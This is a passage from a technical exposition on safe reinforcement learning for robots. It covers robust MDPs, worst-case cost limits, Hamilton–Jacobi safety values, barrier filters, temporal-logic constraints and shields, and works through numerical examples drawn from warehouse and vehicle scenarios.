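The other sense of "worst case" addresses a designer's uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A robust MDP replaces the single transition model P with a set 𝒫 of plausible models, called the uncertainty set. Training then looks for the policy with the best expected return under whichever model in the set is worst for that policy:

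$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; J_r(\pi,P)$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes worst-case optimisation as a game in which an adversary chooses the model after seeing the policy. Designers can build the set of models the adversary can choose from by estimating each transition probability from data and allowing it to be wrong by up to ε, with a smaller ε for transitions they have observed more often.

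For a safety limit, the worst model is the one with the highest expected cost. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1,000 to a warehouse robot hitting a person, and knows only that this happens on between 0.1% and 1% of trips. The expected cost per trip is then between 1 and 10. If the maximum allowed expected cost is 5 and the best estimate of the probability is 0.3%, the policy passes an ordinary expected-cost limit, because 0.003 × 1,000 = 3. It fails the robust limit, because the expected cost under the worst model is 10. To pass, the designer must change the robot's behaviour or gather evidence that the probability is at most 0.5%.

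A robust limit still averages over outcomes within the worst model. If the range were 0.1% to 0.5%, the policy would pass, although it could hit a person on one trip in 200, or one person a day at 200 trips a day. The robust limit protects against underestimating the accident rate, but it does not forbid accidents. Under the minimax criterion, this policy's cost would be 1,000 for either range.

CVaR is also a worst-model score. It equals the highest average cost under any distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. For policy C at α = 0.1, the accident probability can rise from 1% to 10%, which gives the CVaR of 100 calculated earlier.

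If the set comes from data and contains the true model with 95% probability, the robust calculation also gives a statistical guarantee. Grand-Clément notes that, with at least 95% probability, the chosen policy's true expected return is then at least its calculated worst-case value.

### Why the set is usually rectangular

For a general uncertainty set, finding the worst model for even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each state independently of the other states. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, it also chooses independently for each action. The best worst-case value of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

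$$V(s) = \max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state. An algorithm can start with a guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that another standard algorithm, policy iteration, is efficient when each probability can vary within a fixed distance of its estimate.

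Rectangularity can make the worst case worse than anything that could happen. Suppose each trip crosses two aisles, and all the pickers work in one of them, but the designer does not know which. Crossing the occupied aisle has an expected cost of 4, and crossing the empty one has none. The total is 4 in either case, within the budget of 5. A rectangular set lets the adversary put the pickers in both aisles at once, so the total becomes 8 and the policy fails.

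A robot that remembers what has happened can sometimes avoid this kind of pessimism. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but which one is rewarded depends on which of two possible models is correct. Without memory, a policy can do no better than toss a coin each time, which gives a worst-case expected return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy with memory raises this to 4.29, because it tosses a coin once, sees which action works, and gets the reward every time after that.

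### Adding a safety limit to a robust problem

In a robust constrained MDP, the controller maximises its worst-case return while keeping expected cost within a limit under every model in the set. The model that gives the highest cost may differ from the one that gives the lowest return. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* uses this difference to build its example of a positive duality gap.

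The example works like a robot that earns 1 point for each step at its workbench but also has to visit an inspection station. At the bench, it can stay or try to go to the station, and an attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 25% and 75%. After a visit, it returns to the bench. Let γ be 0.5, and require at least 0.1 discounted visits whatever the probability is. (The paper sets the requirement at 1, which no policy in its example can meet.)

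A success probability of 25% is worst for the number of visits, so the robot must attempt a visit on 42% of its steps at the bench. A probability of 75% is worst for return, because the same attempts then take the robot away from the bench more often. These absences reduce its worst-case return to 1.727, the best that a policy without memory can achieve. The lowest bound from the Lagrangian is 1.755, so the gap is about 0.03.

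The robot would achieve the bound of 1.755 if it chose between two policies at the start of each trip, always attempting a visit with probability 45% and otherwise never attempting one. In an ordinary CMDP, a robot can achieve the same averages by randomising at each step. Here, the right probability for each step depends on how often attempts succeed, which the robot does not know. A robot that could remember its initial choice would close the gap in this example. According to the paper, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that strong duality holds for a different class of policies from the usual one.

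Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) avoids the multiplier altogether. Each round works as follows:

1. Estimate the return and each cost under the model that is worst for it.
2. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, change the policy only to reduce that cost.
3. If all costs are acceptable and the return is close to or above the current target, save the policy and make its return the new target.
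4. If the costs are acceptable but the return is too low, change the policy only to raise the return.

Saving acceptable policies matters because the last policy may be over the limit, as it can be with Lagrangian methods.

RRPO's guarantee has two error terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds of training. The other is proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set (the largest difference between any two models in it), and more training does not reduce it. The same term appears in the bound on how far the final policy may exceed its limits. A designer who is less certain about the model needs a larger set and therefore gets a weaker guarantee.

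In a small grid world, the training environment was deterministic but the test environment made the robot slip. RRPO learned a longer route away from the obstacles, while a similar method without robustness learned the shortest route. In another task, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. In the worst case, with gravity raised by 20%, RRPO had a much lower cost than the non-robust method. Both tests are small, but they show the intended effect. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) applies a related approach to long-run averages, using samples from only one nominal model, such as a simulator.

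### Training against disturbed observations

A robot's sensors can also be wrong. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to stay within a cost limit when an attacker alters each observation by up to a fixed amount. The disturbances are coupled over time, so they can build up from one step to the next.

Their cost critic assumes that the policy will take the most costly action that any permitted disturbance could cause. If Ω(s′) is the set of actions the attacker can cause in state s′, the critic learns to satisfy

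$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q_c(s',a')\Big]$$

The maximum covers the attacker's choices, but the expectation still averages over random next states, so an accident that happens by chance on 1% of trips counts at 1% of its cost. Two further constraints make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ball and car, which either circled a hazard or ran between safety boundaries. The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian with a damped multiplier. For comparison, they also trained a version of it against a different attacker, which chooses the disturbance with the highest expected cost at each step. The table gives average costs over 50 episodes and ten random seeds. "Attacked" means disturbed by the time-coupled attacker.

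| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, no attack | PPO-Lagrangian, attacked | Rival, attacked | TCRL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.8 | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The results for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian are a good reason to test constrained policies under disturbance. On Car-Run, it had no cost in normal conditions but averaged 30.8 under attack. Without an attack, TCRL had zero cost on all four tasks, and its return was 7% to 17% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. Much of TCRL's safety seems to come from its worst-case critic. Removing the critic raised TCRL's cost under attack from 1.6 to 27.6 on Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 on Car-Run.

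However, the time-coupled attack was not the worst case for TCRL. The attacker used to train the rival policy caused TCRL a higher cost on all four tasks (15.6 instead of 3.8 on Ball-Circle), and the rival had a lower cost than TCRL under that attack on every task. TCRL's return was also higher under the time-coupled attack than without it, although the attacker was supposed to reduce return. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's defensive style, but it also suggests that the attacker was weak against this policy. A low cost under one trained attacker therefore does not establish that the worst-case cost is low.

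### How large should the uncertainty set be?

If the set contains only one model, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Adding models can never raise a policy's worst-case return or lower its worst-case cost, so a larger set generally produces a more cautious robot.

For example, take the earlier choice between a safe route with a return of 5 and a shortcut with a return of 10. Suppose the robot now has an estimated 0.3% chance of hitting a person on the shortcut. Hitting a person has a cost of 1,000, which is the shortcut's only cost, and the budget is 5. The table shows the best policy for different upper limits on the probability of hitting a person.

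| Highest accident probability in the set | Worst expected cost of the shortcut | Trips by shortcut | Expected return | Accidents per 100,000 trips if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 100% | 10 | 300 |
| 1% | 10 | 50% | 7.5 | 150 |
| 2% | 20 | 25% | 6.25 | 75 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.025 | 1.5 |

Doubling the upper limit from 0.5% to 1% halves the number of accidents but reduces the return by a quarter. The last row assumes complete ignorance about the shortcut, so in the worst model every trip through it ends in an accident. Even then, the robot takes the shortcut on one trip in 200, because the limit still applies to an average over the robot's own random choices.

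*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised learner that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models. An explicit parameter controls how many models the set includes. The aim is to avoid failures that nobody has listed in advance, which a hand-written cost function cannot do.

A large set is not enough if it covers the wrong uncertainties. A set that varies gravity by 20% gives no protection against a loose wheel. Simulator data can also make a set misleadingly small. More simulated trips narrow the range around the simulator's accident rate, but the real rate may lie outside that range, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

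## Can a controller be trained never to enter a failure state?

Limits on expected cost allow some accidents, as do tail limits and expected-cost limits that hold under the worst model in a set. A stricter specification forbids failure altogether. It replaces the running total of cost with a safety margin g(s), which is negative in failure states and zero or more everywhere else. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, g can be the gap in metres. The smallest margin along the trajectory must be at least zero, so large margins at other steps cannot offset a collision.

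### The smallest margin a controller can keep

The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin the controller can keep over all future time, starting from state s, if it acts as well as possible while disturbances act as badly as possible. Computing V is the aim of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive a recursion for it. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is lower:

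$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{w}\, V(s')\Big\}$$

Here s′ is the state that follows action a and disturbance w, such as a push or a slippery patch of floor. The designer specifies the allowed disturbances in advance. If V(s) is zero or more, the controller can avoid failure forever under all of them. If V(s) is negative, some sequence of allowed disturbances leads to failure whatever the controller does, even if the robot has not touched anything yet.

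Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, which is 10 m. If a second model allows for a dusty floor, with worst-case braking of only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 12.5 m. With a gap of 11 m, V is 11 − 10 = 1 m in the first model and 11 − 12.5 = −1.5 m in the second, although the current margin is 11 m in both. To be safe at that distance in the second model, the vehicle must be travelling at no more than about 9.4 m/s.

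The same calculation applies to a robot taking blind corners. If the allowed disturbances include a person stepping out 2 m ahead, and worst-case braking is 4 m/s², the robot may take the corner at no more than 4 m/s. If the person may appear 0.5 m ahead, the limit is 2 m/s, and neither limit depends on how often people step out.

### Making the safety value learnable

Engineers traditionally computed V on a grid of states. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has 10¹² points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that six dimensions is about the practical limit. The state of a legged robot has several times as many dimensions.

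Reinforcement learning can handle more dimensions, but it cannot use the recursion unmodified. For example, a vehicle permanently parked 5 m from a wall has a true safety value of 5. Its next state is the same as its current one, so the recursion becomes V = min{5, V}. A wrong estimate of −3 also satisfies this equation, so training would never correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version that solves this:

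$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{w}\, V(s')\Big\}$$

With γ = 0.99, one update moves the parked vehicle's estimate from −3 to −2.92, and further updates bring it to 5. Li and colleagues prove that updating all the states once multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and that the discounted value approaches the original one as γ approaches 1.

For γ below 1, the discounted value can be too optimistic. It equals the average smallest margin if the episode could end at any step with probability 1 − γ, so failures that are further away count for less. The vehicle with an 11 m gap and braking of 4 m/s² cannot avoid the obstacle. If it makes 50 decisions a second, its discounted value is about +2.5 at γ = 0.99, which wrongly marks it as safe, and about −1 at γ = 0.999, which has the correct sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted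 Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives another discounted recursion that converges in the same way but keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states where the original analysis puts it.

A policy that only maximises V stays as far from danger as it can, so the vehicle would park. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate task policy, which may take any action that keeps the safety value at zero or above. They tested the method on a cart balancing a pole and a drone tracing a circle between two heights, with disturbances up to half as strong as the controls. The trained policies did not violate the constraints against the adversary that the method had learned. SAC-Lagrangian violated them substantially, and so did a reachability method trained without disturbances.

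However, the training step is less strict than the theory. It applies one multiplier to the average safety value over sampled states, so a high value in one state can offset a negative value in another. Li and colleagues also report considerable violations during training and recommend training only in a simulator.

### A hard limit on accumulated harm

Some harms, such as wear on a joint, matter only in total, so a margin on the current state does not describe them. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues for such constraints with the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99% success rate may not be enough.

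The method adds the unspent budget z to the robot's state and updates it at each step, as in the constraint conversions described earlier. While z is zero or more, the robot receives its usual task score. Once z is negative, it receives an infinite penalty at every step. A policy with any chance of going over budget then has an expected score of minus infinity, so ordinary training to maximize the average score would rule it out.

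Sauté RL changes the environment, so it works with any standard training algorithm. The policy can also learn to act more cautiously as its budget runs down. If training episodes start with different budgets, a single policy can work for all of them.

Training cannot use an infinite penalty, so in practice the penalty is a finite number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty as n grows. But any finite penalty turns the hard limit back into a trade-off. If a shortcut gains 5 extra points and going over budget loses 1,000 points in all, the best policy takes the shortcut whenever its chance of an overrun is below 0.5%. Tetteh and Fleming's four training runs with the budget in the state, described earlier, did not control the tail either.

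### Overriding the policy near the boundary

Designers can also leave the learned policy alone and add a safety filter, a component that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The least-restrictive kind allows an action if V stays at zero or above under every allowed disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest action available. With worst-case braking of 4 m/s², such a filter lets the vehicle drive at 10 m/s until the gap is about 12.5 m, then brakes fully. (A shield does a similar job, using a temporal-logic formula.)

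A filter can protect a robot while it is learning if V is available beforehand. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), a real quadrotor drone learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

The drawback is that a least-restrictive filter intervenes at the last moment. If the policy keeps heading for the boundary, control switches back and forth between the policy and the fallback, and the robot jerks or stalls. A small error in V also matters most at the boundary, because no margin is left to absorb it.

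A control barrier function allows earlier and gentler intervention by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. One simple form requires

$$\min_{w} V(s') \ge \beta\, V(s)$$

with β between 0 and 1. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose β is 0.99 and the vehicle makes 50 decisions a second. At a steady 10 m/s, V falls by 0.2 m per step, which is 1% of 20 m. The vehicle therefore has to start slowing gently when V reaches 20, at a gap of 32.5 m, instead of braking hard at 12.5 m.

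*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the safety value function V can serve as the barrier function. The safest action never lowers V, so every safe state has a permitted action. Barrier functions derived by hand often cover only part of the set of safe states, whereas this one covers all of it.

Oh and colleagues trained a neural version for a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. An adversary could push anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons, and the robot failed if any corner of its torso came within 10 cm of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time with no filter, 38% with a least-restrictive filter and 100% with the barrier filter. The least-restrictive filter also often stopped the robot from making progress. With only 50 trials, the barrier filter's true failure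 rate could still be a few per cent.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a barrier filter to a deliberately poor racing controller. In simulation, the unfiltered car crashed in about half of the trials. The filtered car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds each. It averaged above 9 m/s out of a possible 10 and was about as fast on tracks it had not trained on. A small physical car with the filter completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered controller collided three times in its first lap.

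### Capping the task value with the safety value

A filter corrects a policy that learned its task without regard to safety, which can waste effort. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy for both. Their recursion for the value of taking action a under disturbance w is

$$Q(s,a,w) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,g\} + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\,r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\min_{w'} Q(s',a',w')\big],\; Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a,w)\Big\}$$

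Q_safe is the discounted safety value of the policy being trained. A second critic learns it at the same time, but at a faster rate. The inner minimum enforces safety because it keeps an action's value from going much above its safety value, however high the expected reward.

Suppose one action would earn a return of 500 but lead to a smallest margin of −1.5. Two others would earn 400 and 300, with smallest margins of 1 and 2. The cap gives the three actions values of roughly −1.5, 1 and 2, so the robot rejects the unsafe action but also prefers the less productive of the safe ones. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply all margins by a large number K. With K = 1,000, the caps are −1,500, 1,000 and 2,000, so the safe actions keep their values of 400 and 300 and the robot picks the one with the higher return.

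The K needed to guarantee the best safe return grows without limit as the smallest margin that safe policies leave approaches zero. But a very large K can make training unstable. Rao and colleagues tuned K by hand to between 200 and 1,200, depending on the task.

The first experiment was a small problem solved exactly, without neural networks. A point on a line earned more reward the closer it came to position 1.2, but had to stay below 1. Every method avoided all violations, so they were compared by the average return they lost relative to the best safe policy. A least-restrictive filter lost 0.45. Choosing the safe action with the highest unconstrained task value lost 0.30. The joint method lost nothing at K = 20,000, but 0.54 at 10,000 and 5.6 at 1,000. On this problem, a simple filter was better than the joint method unless K was very large.

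The neural version, JointSAC, did much better than a filter on harder tasks. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated tasks in which robots run or balance while an adversary pushes them, with 1,500 test episodes per task. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. The table shows average return for five of the tasks, with average cost in brackets.

| Task | JointSAC | Least-restrictive filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
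|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) | 1,000 (0.00) |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Walker2d, speed limit (v1) | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

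JointSAC had a higher return than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks, and its average cost never exceeded 0.03, though it was not zero on every task. On Hopper, a cost of 0.03 means about 45 unsafe steps in 1,500 episodes, or a fall in about 3% of episodes if each fall ends its episode. The tasks are also the kind where Tetteh and Fleming found the tail controllable, and none required the robot to navigate among hazards.

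### What the joint operator guarantees

Rao and colleagues prove that once training reaches a suitable set of values, a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe forever, with probability one, under every allowed sequence of disturbances. The proof applies to problems small enough to store in a table. It covers the policy those values produce but not exploration during training. Keeping the robot safe during training would require a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore.

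This formula and the one for Q_safe both take an expectation over next states. As in TCRL, they therefore consider the worst case only for the disturbance and average over other randomness. Suppose an action leads to a safety value of 1 with probability 99.9% and of −100 with probability 0.1%. The average is about 0.9, so the action looks safe although it fails once in 1,000 attempts.

The theorem deals with this by assuming that the safety critic gives a clearly negative value to every action that has any chance of leaving the set of safe states under some disturbance. The action in the example breaks that assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it. To satisfy the assumption, the designer would have to set the margin for that failure below −999, much as an expected-cost limit needs a huge cost to rule out a rare accident. Discounting can also break the assumption, as it does for the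 vehicle with a value of +2.5.

Averaging is no longer a problem if the action and disturbance together fully determine the next state. A designer can make this true by treating every chance event as a disturbance, including the person who steps out on 1% of trips. The robot then has to be ready for all these events on every trip. Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative, and they describe guarantees for random dynamics as an open research problem.

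### Why a neural network's safety value is not a proof

The theorems about V assume an exact solution. A neural network only approximates one, and near the boundary a small error can change the sign of V. Errors can also spread, because each estimate is trained on the network's own estimate for the next state. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks their guarantee. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with a related method. In theory, a policy that takes only safe actions never leaves the set of safe states, but the learned policy only approximates this.

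Feng and colleagues measured how wrong a learned V can be. A simulated drone with a 13-dimensional state had to pass through a gate while staying within strict speed limits. ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning baseline that both Oh's and Rao's training methods build on, classified about 68% of states as safe. But when the drone started from any of the states tested, ISAACS's own policy failed to keep it safe. No controller could keep the drone safe from most of the states, because gravity soon accelerates it past a speed limit.

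Feng and colleagues' own method classified 3.7% of states as safe, and a statistical check confirmed nearly all of these. The check runs the policy from many sampled states to find a region where, with near-certain confidence, at most 1% of states lead to a violation. It found no such region for ISAACS. Feng and colleagues chose the task and ran ISAACS themselves, so it may do better elsewhere. Still, the result is a strong reason to check a learned V by simulation before relying on it, although even a region that passes may contain some states that lead to failure.

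### When a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound

Even an exact V covers only the disturbances in the stated set. Suppose a filter is designed for braking of at least 4 m/s², so it starts to brake a vehicle moving at 10 m/s when an obstacle is 12.5 m away. If oil on the floor reduces braking to 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. Designing for 3 m/s² would have prevented this collision, but the vehicle would have had to slow down earlier on every trip.

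Rao and colleagues found a similar limit in their experiments. They set the strength of the adversary's pushes for each robot, and report that stronger pushes caused many violations under every algorithm, including theirs. The near-zero costs in the table therefore apply to pushes just below the strength at which all the methods failed.

One precaution is to make the assumed disturbance bound adjustable. Feng and colleagues give their network the bound as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. They used 0.1 in simulation and 0.2 on the physical car, where delays and modelling errors were larger. The 2019 framework instead compares the robot's motion during flight with the model's predictions, and intervenes when the observations reduce confidence in the safety analysis. In an experiment with a strong external disturbance, the drone retreated from it safely.

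## What can a temporal-logic formula require that a cost total cannot?

Costs and safety margins usually depend only on the robot's current state, but many instructions concern the order and timing of events, such as entering only after the person has left, recharging soon after the battery warning, or staying at the inspection point long enough. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such instructions as formulas that each trajectory either satisfies or violates.

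### Writing a requirement as a formula

An LTL formula combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "person in the cell", using "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and four operators for time.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that |

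Suppose a robot must never enter a work cell while a person is inside. Let "robot" and "person" mean that each is in the cell. The formula G ¬(robot ∧ person) forbids them from ever being there together, so a person who walks in on a working robot violates it. If the rule is only about the robot's own entry, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{person} \wedge \neg\text{robot}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{robot}\big)$$

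Whenever the person is inside and the robot is outside, the robot must still be outside at the next step. The two rules differ in who is at fault, and the designer has to choose one.

The rule "after a low-battery signal, reach the charger" becomes G(low → F charger). No finite recording can prove that a robot has broken this rule, because it might still reach the charger later. Signal temporal logic (STL) solves this with time limits and also allows comparisons of measured quantities. For example, G(battery < 20% → F[0,60] distance ≤ 0.1) requires the robot to be within 10 cm of the charger at some point in the 60 seconds after any low reading.

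With the deadline, every violation becomes certain at a definite point. LTL formulas with this property are called safety formulas. Any trajectory that violates one starts with a bad prefix, a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues give the example of requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

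### From a formula to an automaton

Software can use an automaton to check a formula without storing the whole trajectory. The automaton has a finite number of modes and changes mode at each step according to which facts are true. In a small example adapted from *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023), the robot must be at an inspection station on two consecutive steps out of steps 0, 1 and 2.

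| Current mode | If at the station | If elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mode 1 | Mode 2 |
| Mode 1 (there at step 0) | Done | Failed |
| Mode 2 (away at step 0) | Mode 3 | Failed |
| Mode 3 (arrived at step 1) | Done | Failed |

Suppose one robot is away at step 0 and at the station at steps 1 and 2. Its automaton goes from the start to mode 2, then mode 3, then "done". A second robot is at the station at step 0, away at step 1 and back at step 2. Its automaton goes to mode 1 and then to "failed", where it stays. Both robots spend two steps at the station and one step away, so any cost that depends only on location gives them the same undiscounted total.

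The policy also needs the mode as an input, because a robot in mode 1 must stay where it is. Training therefore uses pairs (s, q) of robot state and mode, which together form the product of the MDP and the automaton. When the robot moves to a new state s′, the automaton updates q based on the facts that are true in s′. Lin and colleagues also add the time remaining to each pair, since a robot with plenty of time can collect rewards elsewhere before a required visit.

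In the product, a formula becomes a one-off cost of 1 for entering "failed", like the failure cost described earlier, so a limit on undiscounted expected cost can cap the probability of violation. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove a result of this kind for STL formulas with up to two layers of time operators. They reduce the problem to a CMDP and solve it with a multiplier. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a corner of a grid by a deadline and stay there for one time unit. With required success probabilities of 50% and 90%, the learned policies succeeded in 50.1% and 89.7% of 10,000 runs.

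So for deadlines and other safety formulas, temporal logic has an advantage only over costs without memory. The fragile-cargo problem, for example, needed one extra bit of memory. The formula ¬(F brake₁ ∧ F brake₂), meaning "do not brake hard on both ramps", can be translated into an automaton that stores this bit, so the designer does not have to work out what the robot must remember.

The memory makes the learning problem larger. In Kalagarla and colleagues' tests, a grid of 36 cells grew to 324 states, and a grid of 16 cells grew to 768 under a formula that required repeated visits to two places. A deadline of 30 steps needs about 30 modes, so a 30-second deadline for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would need about 1,500. The facts given to the automaton also have to be correct, because it records no violation if the camera misses the person in the cell.

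### How a probability of success can hide risk

A robot in a random world often cannot satisfy a formula every time, so designers commonly aim for the highest probability of satisfying it. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, show what can go wrong. (The ω-regular requirements are a class that includes every LTL formula.) In their example, a robot should reach a target and always avoid unsafe states:

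$$(\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{unsafe}) \wedge (\mathbf{F}\,\text{target})$$

Action a is always safe but reaches the target only 50% of the time. Action b leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time. If b reaches the target the other 60% of the time, it satisfies the formula more often than a does, so the policy most likely to satisfy the formula always takes b. Under the formula, failing to reach the target and entering an unsafe state are equally bad, although for most robots the second is far worse.

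To fix this, Wagner and colleagues separate the two parts. The robot maximises the probability of reaching the target, subject to staying safe with probability at least 0.9. If it takes b with probability p, it is unsafe with probability 0.4p, which can be at most 0.1, so it chooses p = 0.25. The robot then reaches the target 52.5% of the time instead of 60%, and the probability of entering an unsafe state falls from 40% to 10%.

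This is a large improvement, but as with the warehouse shortcut, the best policy uses the whole risk allowance and chooses at random when to take the dangerous option.

### Why the robot may need to remember a coin toss

For formulas about behaviour that continues forever, a policy may need to remember more than the automaton's mode. An example from Wagner and colleagues is like the case of a robot at a loading dock that can, at each step, either stay or leave permanently. The robot must eventually leave on at least 90% of runs and, within that limit, maximise the probability of working at the dock forever.

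A policy without memory has the same probability of leaving at every step. If that probability is zero, the robot never leaves and breaks the constraint. If it is even 1%, the robot is certain to leave eventually. The robot can do better by tossing a weighted coin once at the start and remembering the result. It then leaves on 90% of runs and stays forever on the other 10%.

Wagner and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that picks at random between two policies and then follows the chosen one forever. Both policies depend only on the robot's state and the automata's modes, so the only other thing the robot has to remember is which one it picked. One of the two may be much less safe than the other, as with the warehouse robots that always take the shortcut. If the constraint must hold with probability one, the random choice is unnecessary.

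### Never hit a person

For the warehouse, the natural formula is G ¬hit, which means "never hit a person". Policies A and B satisfy it on every trip, and policy C satisfies it on 99% of trips. The table shows how the result depends on the required probability, the period and the events included.

| Requirement | A | B (scraped shelves) | C (a person is hit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hit a person, with probability 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
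| Never hit a person on a trip, with probability at least 99% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Never hit a person in a day of 200 trips, with probability at least 99% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Never hit a person or scrape a shelf on a trip, with probability at least 99% | Pass | Fail | Pass |

C fails a requirement to avoid hitting anyone with probability one, whatever cost the designer would have assigned to an injury. It meets a requirement of 99% per trip, even though it hits an average of two people a day. If trips are independent, C gets through a whole day without hitting anyone only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). To meet a 99% requirement over the whole day, a policy can hit someone on at most about one trip in 20,000.

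The last requirement combines two kinds of harm in one formula and ranks the policies in the wrong order, as the 5% chance constraint did. Writing separate formulas for people and shelves, each with its own probability, avoids this.

### Building a shield

A shield enforces a safety formula while the robot runs by blocking or replacing actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method to reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds.

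The method builds the shield before training starts:

1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment that includes everything that might happen. Here, the model is the range of possible flows.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the controller chooses an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Mark the failure states as lost, then keep marking any state in which the environment can force the game into a lost state whatever the controller does.
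5. Allow only actions that lead to unmarked states, whatever the environment does next.

The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. The shield is calculated in a similar way to the safety value function, but with a finite game instead of continuous motion.

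The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. Either way, the formula holds from the first training step, whatever the learner does, provided the environment stays within the model. The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model would make that action dangerous. A shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training, because the learner may keep proposing unsafe ones.

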